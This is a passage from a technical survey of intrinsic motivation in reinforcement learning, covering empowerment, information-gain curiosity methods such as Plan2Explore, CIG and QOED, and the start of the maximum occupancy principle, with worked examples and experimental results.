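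One reply is to direct the drive at people's power instead of the agent's own. Shah and colleagues' pendulums had already shown that one agent can act to increase another's empowerment. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, argue that the usual measure is unsuitable for people because it does not show whether they can attain their goals. They define a person's power as

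$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

where *C*<sub>g</sub> is the probability that the person attains a possible goal *g*, with less credit for a longer wait. They suggest ζ = 2, which favours reliable options. Two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0. Their full objective gives priority to people with little power, and they argue that it would lead an AI system to accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. So far they support this with proofs and simplified examples, and the system would need a good model of how people behave.

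## Whether empowerment prepares an agent for later tasks

The agents in Crafter gathered materials and made tools without having a task, and a player with a task would often need the same things. In *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2014), Salge, Glackin and Polani proposed the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, which holds that empowerment gives an agent a motivation that does not depend on a task but leads to behaviour that helps with a range of goals. Their everyday example is a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

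They also pointed out an exception. An agent that maximises empowerment will not go to a state with low empowerment, even if a user wants it to. They left open when maximising empowerment would help with a task specified later. *The Geometry of Empowerment* partly answers this question with one theorem that supports the hypothesis and several counterexamples.

### The futures an agent can reach

An agent that starts in state *s*<sub>0</sub> and follows a policy π will spend more time in some states than in others. Its discounted state distribution records this:

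$$p^{\pi}(s_+|s_0)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P^{\pi}(s_t=s_+|s_0)$$

This is the probability that the agent is in state *s*<sub>+</sub> after a random delay like the one in SEE, where shorter delays are more likely. Each policy gives one such distribution, and 𝒫(*s*<sub>0</sub>) is the set of all distributions the agent can produce from *s*<sub>0</sub>.

If an agent can produce two distributions over states, it can also produce any mixture of them, for instance by choosing at random at the start which behaviour to follow. In a world with finitely many states, the set of distributions it can produce is therefore a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Its corners are distributions produced by policies that never act at random. In a world with three states, every distribution is a point in a triangle, and the reachable ones fill some region inside it.

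The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution *p* is from another distribution *q*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

It is zero when *p* and *q* are identical and large when states that are common under *p* are unlikely under *q*. Swapping *p* and *q* changes the result, so it is not an ordinary distance.

The central theorem is that potential empowerment, the most control available from a state, equals the radius of the reachable set on this measure:

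$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)=\min_{q}\ \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s_0)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

One can think of *q* as a forecast of where the agent will be, made without knowing which skill it will use. The best forecast makes the worst misfit to any behaviour as small as possible, and that misfit is the empowerment. If the agent can reliably reach any of four places, the best forecast gives each a probability of one quarter, and each skill is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, from the forecast (ignoring the time spent at the start). If all the agent's actions have the same consequences, the set is a single point, so its radius, the empowerment, is zero.

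*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) had described empowerment more loosely as the size or volume of this set. But a radius depends only on the most extreme behaviours, so an agent can gain new behaviours closer to the centre without raising its empowerment.

The theorem also covers noisy and continuous worlds, where counting reachable states does not work. But it applies a long-known relation in information theory between a channel's capacity and its radius, so it explains what empowerment measures without yet showing that empowerment is useful.

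### Keys and doorways

A five-by-five grid world shows how this kind of centrality differs from being in the middle of a map. The agent starts at the bottom of a hallway. A key lies at the top, and the agent needs it to enter parts of the grid. An agent rewarded for empowerment goes up the hallway, picks up the key and then settles in the centre. Without the key, it could reach fewer futures from the same place.

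The agent doesn't need to be told what keys are for. However, the researchers supplied the exact rules of the world and searched for possible skills by solving 1,000 randomly chosen reward problems for every starting state. This is practical in a tiny grid but not for a robot.

Doorways also tend to score high. Suppose an agent in a doorway has one skill for the room on the left and one for the room on the right, and the left skill ends in a certain cell one time in five. An agent that keeps returning to the doorway and repeating the left skill needs five attempts on average to end in that cell. If it picks one of the two skills at random each time, it needs ten. Committing to the right choice of skill therefore saves ln 10 − ln 5, or 0.69 nats. Potential empowerment is the largest average saving of this kind:

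$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\mathbb{E}[H(s_0\to s_+)]-\ln\mathbb{E}[H(s_0\to s_+|z)]\Big]$$

Here *H* is the number of attempts the agent needs to end in *s*<sub>+</sub>, first using a random skill each time and then using skill *z* every time. The choice of skill makes a large difference in a doorway because the two rooms are equally close. An agent deep inside one room must spend time getting to the door before it can enter the other, whichever skill it uses.

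The evidence that doorways have the highest empowerment comes from 8-by-8 grids with internal walls. The formula holds for every state, so it does not prove this. Empowerment was highest at the doorway when the agent looked about 19 steps ahead on average, but it was also high in the middle of each room when the agent looked only one step ahead on average.

### A guarantee for unknown rewards

The main result in favour of the hypothesis concerns an agent that already has a set of skills and then receives a reward function. It picks the skill with the highest expected return. Averaged over possible reward functions *r*, its return is

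$$J(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_z\sum_s p(s|s_0,z)\,r(s)\Big]\ \ge\ \frac{I(Z;S_+|S_0=s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

where *c* is about 0.8. Each nat of information that the choice of skill carries about the future thus guarantees an average return of roughly 0.5. The best possible guarantee from a state is proportional to its potential empowerment.

The proof assumes that the world has finitely many states and that the reward in each state is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/*b*(*s*), where *b* is a reference distribution over states. If *b* is uniform, the variance equals the number of states. With this scaling, describing the same world more finely by splitting each state in two does not change the results. The proof also assumes that the agent is in *s*<sub>0</sub> when the reward arrives and that it identifies the best skill without trial and error.

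Since rewards average zero, any behaviour fixed in advance has an expected return of zero. *J* therefore measures the value of choosing a behaviour after finding out what the task is.

The proof has two steps. Compare any skill *z* with the average over all skills. The best skill earns at least as much as the better of these two, and because both have mean zero, the better one earns half their average absolute difference. That difference follows a bell curve with standard deviation

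$$d_z=\Big(\sum_s\frac{\big(p(s|s_0,z)-p(s|s_0)\big)^2}{b(s)}\Big)^{1/2}$$

so *J* is at least *d*<sub>z</sub>/√(2π). The second step shows that the mutual information is at most *c* times the root mean square of *d*<sub>z</sub> across skills. The constant *c* is the largest value that ln(1 + *x*)/√*x* can take.

The guarantee is far below the actual return when there are many skills. Suppose each skill leads reliably to a different end, and only the time spent at the ends counts:

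| Number of ends | Information (nats) | Guaranteed return | Actual average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 2.3 | 25 |

The guarantee is good evidence that empowerment and later performance are related, but it is so loose that a state with less empowerment could still be the better starting point.

### Two reachable ends against three

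*The Geometry of Empowerment* gives an example of such a reversal. From one starting state, the agent can reach either of two outcomes with certainty. From another, it can aim for any of three outcomes, but it reaches the intended one only 77% of the time and otherwise ends up in one of the other two. Empowerment is 0.69 nats in the first state and 0.39 in the second, yet the best skill earns a reward of 0.95 on average from the second state and 0.80 from the first.

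Part of this difference comes from how the theorem scales rewards. The example treats the two cases as separate worlds, so the reward variance is 2 with two ends and 3 with three. If both starting states were in one world with the same reward variance for every end, the order would change back. The first state would then give an average return of 0.56 standard deviations of the reward, compared with 0.55 for the second.

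The general point still holds, because a small change to the example restores the reversal. If the agent reaches the intended one of three ends 80% of the time, the return rises to 0.59 while the empowerment is still only 0.46 nats. Unreliability reduces empowerment much more than it reduces return. An agent that aims for the best end with 80% reliability still collects most of the reward, but an observer who sees where it landed has considerable doubt about where it was aiming.

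### Many distinctions, little difference

In a continuous world, an agent can have high empowerment even when its choice of skill barely affects its return on later tasks. Suppose each of *K* skills takes the agent immediately to a different end point, where it stays. The choice of skill then carries γ ln *K* nats, however close together the end points are. With a million end points inside a ball of radius one millimetre and γ = 0.99, that is 13.7 nats. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the returns of any two skills differ by less than 0.002. With infinitely many end points in the ball, empowerment has no upper limit, but the difference in returns stays below 0.002.

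This is consistent with the guarantee, which assumes that every state has its own independent reward. Under that assumption, two neighbouring positions can have very different values, so distinguishing them is useful. Most realistic rewards for a robot are smoother. Moving a gripper beside a cup one millimetre to the left usually makes little difference to the reward.

This problem had already appeared in practice in skill discovery, where robots earned full reward for holding slightly different poses. Adding noise, as in the pendulum experiments, can hide such small differences, but the designer then decides which differences are large enough to count.

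### When some states matter more than others

The guarantee also assumes that rewards vary equally from task to task along every direction, meaning every weighted combination of states. If they don't, the bound is multiplied by √λ<sub>min</sub>, where λ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest variance of the rescaled rewards along any direction. If rewards never vary along some direction, the bound guarantees nothing. For example, if each task gives the same reward to all the ends the agent can reach, the agent's choice of end never matters, however much empowerment it has and however much the reward differs between tasks.

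No other behaviour would have helped in that example. An agent that gives up useful control for useless control is more worrying, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* constructs such a case. A person has one of four goals, and a robot decides which of the person's controls work. In one arrangement, the person can flip any of seven switches unrelated to the goals but cannot reach any goal. In the other, the switches are stuck, but the person can reliably reach whichever goal they have.

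The switches give the person eight choices at each of three steps, including doing nothing, and every choice can be identified from the full history of switch positions. The person's empowerment is therefore 3 log<sub>2</sub> 8, or 9 bits. The second arrangement allows only 13 histories, because the person can reach each of the four goals at any of three times or reach none. Its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 13, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the useless switches.

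The researchers also tested how often the measures disagree in environments not designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every possible outcome was also a possible goal. In 57.8% of them, the state with the highest empowerment was also the state from which the outcome revealed most about the person's goal. A random choice among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so empowerment was a fairly good guide, although the researchers describe the result as close to a coin flip. Empowerment agreed less well with a score based on the chance of attaining each goal (a rank correlation of 0.58, against 0.75 for the information about goals).

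These environments favour empowerment because they contain nothing irrelevant for the agent to control. A robot's surroundings contain many irrelevant things, which is why Ji and colleagues restricted the variables that counted towards empowerment in Crafter.

### What a set of skills can cover

An agent may also prepare by learning skills from a fixed starting point rather than looking for a better one. Eysenbach and colleagues originally designed DIAYN, a skill-discovery method, to make later tasks easier. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) examined what this kind of learning can achieve at best, and the radius theorem extends that work.

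"The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning" showed that skills which maximise mutual information lie at corners of the set of reachable state distributions. For any reward that depends only on the state, some corner is optimal, and every corner is optimal for some reward. Each learned skill is therefore optimal for at least one task.

However, the skills cannot cover all tasks. In a world with |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, there can be up to |*A*|<sup>|*S*|</sup> corners, but maximising mutual information generally yields at most |*S*| different skills, because all the skills must be equally far from their average. That average has |*S*| − 1 free numbers and the common distance adds one more, while each skill imposes an equation. For a grid of 25 cells with five actions, the limits are 25 skills and about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> corners. Many of those corners may not exist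 in a particular world, but an agent given more codes will only learn duplicate skills, not reach the corners it misses. In one of the paper's three-state examples, the best set contained just two skills.

Their positive result concerns the average of the skills. Suppose an opponent picks the hardest possible reward after the agent has chosen a starting distribution ρ over states. The agent then moves to a new distribution ρ*, and its cost is

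$$\underbrace{\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]}_{\text{return it misses}}\;+\;\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)}_{\text{distance it moves}}$$

where ρ<sup>+</sup> is the best distribution for that reward. The average distribution of the learned skills makes the worst-case cost as small as possible. Maximising mutual information pushes the individual skills apart, but in doing so it places their average as close as possible to the most distant behaviour.

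The smallest worst-case adaptation cost equals the maximum mutual information. A state with more empowerment therefore has a higher adaptation cost by this measure, because a task can require behaviour further from the starting point. This is compatible with the later guarantee, which measures the return an agent can earn rather than how far its behaviour must change. "Easy to adapt from" has at least two meanings, and empowerment improves only the one based on return.

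Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine acknowledge that their model of adaptation is idealised. In their model, the agent moves directly from one distribution of states to another, whereas a real learning algorithm changes the weights of a network and must explore to learn the effects of those changes.

In *Task Adaptation from Skills* (2024), Yang, Zhou and colleagues extended the analysis and concluded that skills must be both diverse and easy to separate to help with later tasks. They also replaced the KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance, much as METRA does. One of their algorithms can in theory discover every initial policy that might be optimal for a later task, which maximising mutual information cannot do.

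### Empowerment as pre-training

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis more directly in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*. They trained agents in a grid world with empowerment as the only reward, then gave these agents the task of reaching a particular cell and compared them with agents that learned the task from scratch.

The researchers calculated the empowerment of every cell exactly. The horizon was a problem, because an agent can get almost anywhere in 32 steps, so 32-step empowerment was nearly the same across the grid and gave the agent little to learn from. A very short horizon also reduced the benefit. They therefore added up the values for many horizons, giving less weight to longer ones:

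$$\mathcal{E}_{\lambda}(s)=\sum_{k=0}^{H}\lambda^{k}\,\mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s)$$

Here ℰ<sub>*k*+1</sub> is the empowerment over *k* + 1 steps, and *H* is the episode length. With λ = 0.95, this worked well without having to find the best single horizon, and the results depended little on the exact value of λ.

The benefit of pre-training varied with the learning algorithm. It was clearest for REINFORCE, a simple method that adjusts the policy using the total reward from each episode. REINFORCE also benefited in a grid where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. Actor-critic agents, which also learn to estimate future reward, improved less. DQN, which learns a value for each action, learned faster and performed better by the end. PPO, a more advanced actor-critic method, showed no clear improvement, though pre-training did not harm it.

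Schneider and colleagues suspect that pre-training makes learning steadier, which matters less for algorithms that already have ways of steadying it. Some of the gain may have a simpler explanation. An agent that has learned to seek empowerment probably starts by moving towards open, central cells, from which even random exploration finds most goals sooner. In support of this, agents trained to seek out cells with high empowerment learned new tasks faster than agents trained only to spread their actions over as many outcomes as possible from wherever they were. Both did better than agents without pre-training.

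The test was also close to the conditions under which theory predicts a benefit. The world had a finite number of cells, and any valid cell could be the goal, so the tasks did not strongly favor some states over others. A more informative test would pre-train a robot on empowerment and then give it tasks that people want done, most of which involve a small part of what the robot can affect. Garg and colleagues came closest with their empowerment bonus, but their agents received it while learning the task, so the experiment did not test whether empowerment can prepare an agent before anyone has chosen a task.

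## Information gain and robots that choose their own experiments

An agent that does not know its future tasks can also prepare by finding out how its world works. Information gain rewards it for doing so. The reward is the change in the agent's beliefs about the world's dynamics, the rules that determine what follows from an action. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about those rules. If action *a* in state *s* leads to *s′*, the gain is the KL divergence of the agent's new beliefs from its old ones:

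$$\mathrm{IG}(s,a,s')=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta|s,a,s')\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

An agent can calculate this only after it has acted. To choose an experiment in advance, it needs the average gain over the outcomes it considers possible. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write this expected gain as

$$\mathrm{EIG}(s,a)=H\big[p(s'|s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[H\big[p(s'|s,a,\theta)\big]\Big]$$

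The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the next state. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the rules exactly. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, and more data can't remove it. The difference between the two terms is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance of the rules.

### What a coin toss is worth

Suppose an agent can toss a coin and considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Its total uncertainty about the first toss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If it knew the coin's bias, the uncertainty left over would on average be

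$$\int_0^1\big[-\theta\ln\theta-(1-\theta)\ln(1-\theta)\big]\,d\theta=\tfrac12$$

so the first toss is worth ln 2 − 0.5, or about 0.19 nats. If the coin is in fact fair and half the tosses so far have come up heads, the value of another toss falls quickly:

| Tosses so far | Surprise of the next toss (nats) | Expected information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.040 |
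| 100 | 0.69 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.0005 |

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent assigned to what happened. Flips of a fair coin remain just as surprising however well the agent knows the coin.

Many curiosity methods reward surprise or another form of prediction error. Suppose such an agent can flip a coin or pull a drawer that always opens. If it starts with no idea whether the drawer will open, the first pull brings 0.69 nats of surprise, the second 0.41 and the tenth only 0.10. The coin stays unpredictable, so the agent soon prefers it to the drawer and to anything else it can learn to predict. This is called the noisy-TV problem, because a television showing static would hold the agent's attention indefinitely.

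A robot can get stuck repeating a movement whose result it cannot predict. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives the example of a robot that keeps running fast into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would require far more precise knowledge of the robot's body and the wall than the robot can obtain.

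### From counts to learning progress

Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) built an early agent of this kind in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*. The agent counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state, and estimates transition probabilities from the counts. The reward for an action is how much these estimates change, measured for instance by the change in their entropy. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then lets the agent work towards rewards several steps away.

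Their larger test world had 100 states in a row, with 100 actions in each. In the first 99 states, one action led to the next state and the others did nothing. In the last state, every action led to a random state, so the agent had most to learn there. The true probabilities had a total entropy of 460.5 nats. The curious agent's model reached 459 nats after 26 million steps, while an agent that acted at random needed 1.6 billion steps. The advantage was much smaller at first because the curious agent needed time to discover where it could learn.

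The most random state in this world also gave the most reward. Rewarding information gain does not keep an agent away from noise, but the reward stops once the agent has learned the probabilities of the outcomes.

Counting is impractical for a robot with continuous sensors. Oudeyer and colleagues instead measured learning progress, the recent fall in the robot's prediction error:

$$\text{progress}=\bar e_{\text{earlier}}-\bar e_{\text{now}}$$

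Each *ē* is an average over about 25 predictions, and the earlier average ends 15 predictions before the current one. Progress is zero for a coin flip, where the error stays high, and for a mastered skill, where the error stays low. Progress is measured in squared error rather than nats, so it is only a practical substitute for information gain.

The two averages must come from similar situations. If a robot switches from a hard activity to an easy one, its prediction error falls even though it has learned nothing. The algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, therefore divides all combinations of sensor readings and actions into regions, each with its own predictor and its own record of errors. When a region contains too many examples, the algorithm splits it so that the outcomes within each part are as similar as possible. The robot usually chooses an action from the region where its predictions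 have recently improved the most, and occasionally acts at random.

The first test used a simulated wheeled robot that could make sounds. Depending on the pitch, a toy moved randomly, jumped to the robot or stood still. When the toy jumped to the robot, its distance from the robot was always close to zero, so it was easy to predict. When the toy stood still, the distance depended on how the robot drove. The robot learned the easy case first, then moved on to the harder one, and mostly avoided the pitches that made the toy move randomly. In 100 runs, it learned the harder case about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that chose its actions at random.

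### The playground experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues then put a real robot, Sony's AIBO dog, on a baby's play mat with toys. It could not walk, but it could turn its head, swing a leg to bash something, and crouch to bite. An action consisted of up to five numbers: two angles for the head, the strength and angle of the swing, and the depth of the crouch. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in the robot's mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it.

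One toy was suitable for biting and another for bashing, but the robot did not know this. It also did not know that it had to face a toy to detect that the toy was swinging. Random actions would therefore have produced few results. After each action, which took about a second, the objects came back to rest. In a run that the researchers describe in detail, the robot went through these stages:

1. It tried all kinds of actions about equally often.
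2. It only looked around.
3. It bit in all directions.
4. It bashed without looking at any particular toy.
5. It moved its gaze around one of the toys.
6. It turned to the bitable toy and often succeeded in biting it.
7. It turned to the other toy and often succeeded in bashing it.

Because each run took hours, the researchers trained a model of the playground on several thousand recorded actions and ran the algorithm 200 times in the model. In 34% of these runs, the robot began by only looking, then progressed from undirected to directed biting and bashing. Every run included a period of frequent successful biting, and 78% included a period of frequent successful bashing.

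The researchers did not build toys into the reward, so the experiment is good evidence that one drive can lead a robot through several activities in a sensible order. But they supplied biting and bashing as ready-made movements, and two of the three sensors detected little besides the effects of those movements. The order probably also depended on how many settings the robot had to explore for each activity, since looking uses two, biting three and bashing four. The researchers compared learning progress with other ways of choosing actions only in the simpler simulation, so the playground experiment does not show that learning progress works better there than another form of curiosity.

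### Neural networks that disagree

Later methods use neural networks to apply information gain to larger worlds. VIME, which Rein Houthooft and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses a network in which each connection weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. These distributions represent the agent's beliefs, and the reward is how far a new observation shifts them. According to Caron and colleagues, updating the distributions can take a lot of computation for complex networks. The agent also receives the reward only after an observation, so it cannot easily use the reward to plan.

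An ensemble is an alternative that requires less computation. The agent trains several networks on the same experience, starting from different random weights, and treats each as a possible model of the world. The expected information gain is then approximately the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

Suppose four networks predict the outcomes of tossing a fair coin and pulling an untried drawer. All four give heads a probability of one half. Two give the drawer a probability of 1 of opening, and the other two give it a probability of 0. The average prediction is one half in both cases, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each network's prediction for the coin also has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the expected information gain from another toss is 0. Each network's prediction for the drawer has an entropy of 0, so the expected information gain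 from pulling it is the full 0.69 nats.

Ramanan Sekar and colleagues used disagreement of this kind in Plan2Explore (2020). The agent learns a model of its world, uses it to simulate short sequences of actions, and receives a reward wherever the networks' predictions differ. It can therefore learn to seek out unfamiliar situations before it has experienced them.

### A proof that the reward fades

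Caron and colleagues supplied a theory that these methods had lacked. They proved that the information gain from any observation approaches zero as the agent collects more data, if its beliefs converge on the truth. Convergence requires, among other things, that the agent did not rule out the truth at the start. They gave no such guarantee for prediction error, which can stay high wherever the world is noisy.

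How quickly the reward fades depends on the world. For one standard kind of model, it falls in the worst case at a rate of

$$n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$$

where *n* is the number of observations, *d* is the number of dimensions of the state and action together, and α measures how smooth the dynamics are. With *d* = 2 and α = 2, halving the reward takes 8 times as much data. A simulated ant in one of their tests has 27 state variables and 8 motors, and at the same smoothness halving the reward would take about 740,000 times as much. Real bodies usually have more regular dynamics than this worst case, and an agent can do better by choosing its observations well. But a robot with many joints is unlikely to run out of things to learn soon.

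They tested the theory in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They added noise that was either the same everywhere or stronger at high speed and near the bottom. While the car acted at random, expected information gain, computed from an ensemble, fell towards zero with both kinds of noise, but prediction error and the entropy of the predictions levelled off well above zero.

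They then let agents plan with the learned model. Within 1,000 steps, agents rewarded for expected information gain got out of the valley in 17 of 20 runs with uniform noise and 18 of 20 with varying noise. Agents rewarded for entropy got out in 10 and 8 runs, respectively. Planning mattered as much as the choice of reward, because agents that received either bonus only after acting never got out with uniform noise. In a maze with the simulated ant, only agents that planned for information gain reached the goal in both versions. However, the ant had an additional reward that encouraged walking, so it did not have to learn its gait from information gain alone.

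### Paying once for each discovery

Plan2Explore scores every imagined step separately, so it rewards an agent repeatedly for the same discovery. Suppose an agent plans to toss one new coin 15 times. If every toss is scored like the first, at 0.19 nats, the plan scores 15 × 0.19, or 2.9 nats. Together the tosses would provide only about 1.0 nat, because each makes the next less informative. Tossing 15 different new coins once each would provide 2.9 nats, but separate scoring gives both plans the same score.

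Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) address this in *CIG*, which stands for Conditional Information Gain. The information in a whole sequence of states is a sum in which each step counts only what the earlier steps did not reveal:

$$I(\theta;s_1,\dots,s_T\,|\,D)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}I(\theta;s_t\,|\,s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},D)$$

where *D* is all the agent's past experience. This is too hard to calculate exactly for large networks, so they approximate it with an ensemble of five. Let δ<sub>m</sub><sup>(t)</sup> be the difference between network *m*'s prediction at step *t* and the ensemble's average. For two steps *j* and *t*, the product

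$$K_{jt}=\frac15\sum_{m=1}^{5}\delta_m^{(j)}\cdot\delta_m^{(t)}$$

is large when the networks disagree in the same way at both. The reward is

$$r_t=\ln\Big(K_{tt}+c-k^{\top}(K_{<t}+cI)^{-1}k\Big)$$

Here *K*<sub>tt</sub> is the disagreement at step *t*, which Plan2Explore rewards, and *c* is an estimate of the noise. The last term removes the part of the disagreement that earlier steps would already have resolved. In that term, *k* lists the products *K*<sub>jt</sub> between step *t* and the earlier steps, *K*<sub><t</sub> contains the products among the earlier steps, and *I* is the identity matrix.

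Suppose two steps each have a disagreement of 1 and the noise is 0.1. If the disagreements are unrelated, each step scores ln 1.1, or 0.10. If they are identical, the second step scores ln(1.1 − 1/1.1), or −1.66. A simplification lets the method work with five networks, but because of it the total is no longer a strict bound on information gain.

Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other methods on 12 simulated tasks, with five runs each and no task reward. Six tasks took place in grid worlds with doors, keys and boxes. The other six involved a four-legged ant in a maze or a robot arm with cubes, buttons and other objects. Five of the 12 were noisy versions, in which a particular action changed the colours of the scene at random, so the agent could keep producing unpredictable novelty without making progress.

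CIG had the best average score, and its estimated chance of beating each of the other methods on a randomly chosen task was at least 79%. In a grid world with seven rooms in a row, it reached the goal about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. In the three noisy grid worlds, only CIG and Plan2Explore still succeeded regularly, and CIG did better in each. Both used the same ensemble, so the difference in their results came from the reward.

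Other methods outperformed CIG in some tests. APT, which rewards visits to varied states, succeeded about twice as often as CIG in a noise-free maze with blocked and locked doors, but it almost never succeeded once the researchers added noise. In a scene with few possible arrangements, two simpler methods covered everything sooner. Removing the correction for earlier steps slowed the ant's exploration but did not prevent it, so the correction seems to be a useful improvement to an ensemble that already copes with noise. The researchers tested the correction only on imagined sequences of about 15 steps, and the computation it requires grows with the cube of the sequence length.

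### Choosing which unknowns to resolve

A robot can also waste time on facts it cannot learn or does not need. *Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated wheeled vehicle by 31 physical quantities, such as mass, friction and motor strength, and a humanoid by 119. Many of these quantities hardly affect the recorded movements, and others have effects that are difficult to tell apart.

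Their method, QOED, starts from the Fisher information matrix *F*. Its entries measure how strongly the probability of the robot's recorded movements changes when one or two of the quantities change slightly. The algorithm keeps a set of quantities that the data can reveal and whose effects are not too similar. It then rewards the robot for the sum of the diagonal entries of

$$F_{kk}-F_{kr}F_{rr}^{-1}F_{rk}$$

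where *k* stands for the quantities it keeps and *r* for the rest. The subtraction removes apparent information that could equally be about the rest. Suppose the data contain 4 units of information about mass and 4 about friction, with an overlap of 3. Ignoring friction would credit the robot with 4 units about mass, but the adjusted value is 4 − 3 × 3/4, or 1.75.

Yu and colleagues compared QOED with rewarding information about every quantity and with ignoring the quantities they had dropped. In simulations of four kinds of robot, QOED's average error in predicting movement was 35% lower than with the first alternative and 22% lower than with the second. It predicted movement better because it learned the quantities that affect movement most, though its estimates of the physical quantities were often no more accurate overall. For the humanoid, it selected 16 of the 119 quantities, and these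 accounted for 53% of the prediction error.

They also tested QOED on two real robots. A Franka robot arm had to work out the mass, inertia and friction of three cubes, pick the one with the highest friction and balance the stack. The researchers describe six trials with each of three arrangements:

| Exploration reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| QOED with a learned model of movement | 89% |
| QOED with a physics-based model | 42% |
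| Selected quantities, ignoring the rest | 17% |
| All quantities | 8% |

The differences are large, but neither 42% nor 8% is a whole number of successes out of 18 trials, so some of the methods may have had fewer trials. The poor result with a physics-based model shows that a good exploration reward cannot make up for a poor model.

The second robot was a four-wheeled Jackal. It had to reach a goal in three situations: with a broken wheel axle, while towing a cart full of rocks, and in a forest with the broken axle. With six trials per situation, QOED had the highest success rate and the lowest prediction error. It spent 52.5% of its exploration time on mass and friction before turning to the wheels and the pull of the cart. The two alternatives spent almost 90% on mass and friction, which left little time for the wheels and the cart.

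These are among the clearest demonstrations that information gain can help a physical robot, but they are less relevant to a robot without a task. The vehicle also had a task reward, its policy had already been trained in simulation, and people had listed the physical quantities it might need to learn. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that methods without such a list are usually more general.

### When there is nothing left to learn

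Once an agent has learned how its world works, no action yields further information gain, so an agent with no other reward has no reason to choose one action over another. Predictive information and empowerment avoid this problem because both can still be high in a world the agent knows perfectly.

One reply is that a learner's curiosity should fade. Caron and colleagues show that as it fades, the agent's combined reward approaches the task reward alone. This avoids the lasting compromise that Zahedi and colleagues found when they gave predictive information a constant weight. QOED is designed to stop exploring once its uncertainty and prediction error are low enough.

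An agent also moves on to a new activity as its interest in the current one fades. Oudeyer and colleagues call an activity that currently offers progress a "progress niche", and point out that such niches disappear as the robot learns to predict them. Schmidhuber similarly describes an infant who is bored by what it already understands and by what it cannot understand, and who keeps looking for new regularities that are easy to learn.

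This is a good answer as long as the world still contains something for the agent to learn. In a world with a fixed number of unknowns, learning slows drastically. For example, the first 100 tosses of a coin provide about 1.9 nats of information, the next 900 about 1.1, and the next 9,000 about 1.1 again. Such learning doesn't meet Zhu and Van Roy's definition of open-endedness, which requires useful information to grow steadily.

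A more serious limitation is that information gain rewards learning the rules, not using them. A robot that fully understands how blocks stack and fall gains no information by building a tower that nobody has built before. Salge and colleagues' block-world agents started with an exact model, so information gain would have given them no reason to build anything. This may help explain why information gain was not consistently related to achievements among people who played Crafter.

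The reward can also fade too early. Networks trained on the same data may agree on a wrong prediction, and the agent then gets no reward for checking it. A changing world causes a similar problem if the agent assumes the rules are fixed. Suppose someone replaces the fair coin with a two-headed one after 100 tosses. After another 100 tosses, all heads, the agent estimates the probability of heads at only about 0.75. A robot whose joints wear out needs to give old data less weight, which would also restore some of its curiosity.

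*Exploration via Empowerment Gain* (2021) combines learning with control by rewarding an agent for improving its estimate of its own empowerment. In simple grid worlds, the agent explored widely but concentrated on places where it had more influence, and avoided traps and very random areas. This reward would presumably also fade once the estimate was accurate, but by then the agent would have learned where it has the most control.

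## Maximum occupancy and the simulated ant

The maximum occupancy principle gives an agent a reason to keep moving even when it has nothing left to learn. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2022; final version in *Nature Communications*, 2024), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues propose that agents act to keep their future sequences of actions and states as varied as possible. Food and safety matter to such an agent only because it can't keep moving without them.

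### The value of having choices

The value of a state *s* under a policy π is the discounted sum of two entropies:

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(H(A|s_t)+\beta H(S'|s_t,a_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]$$

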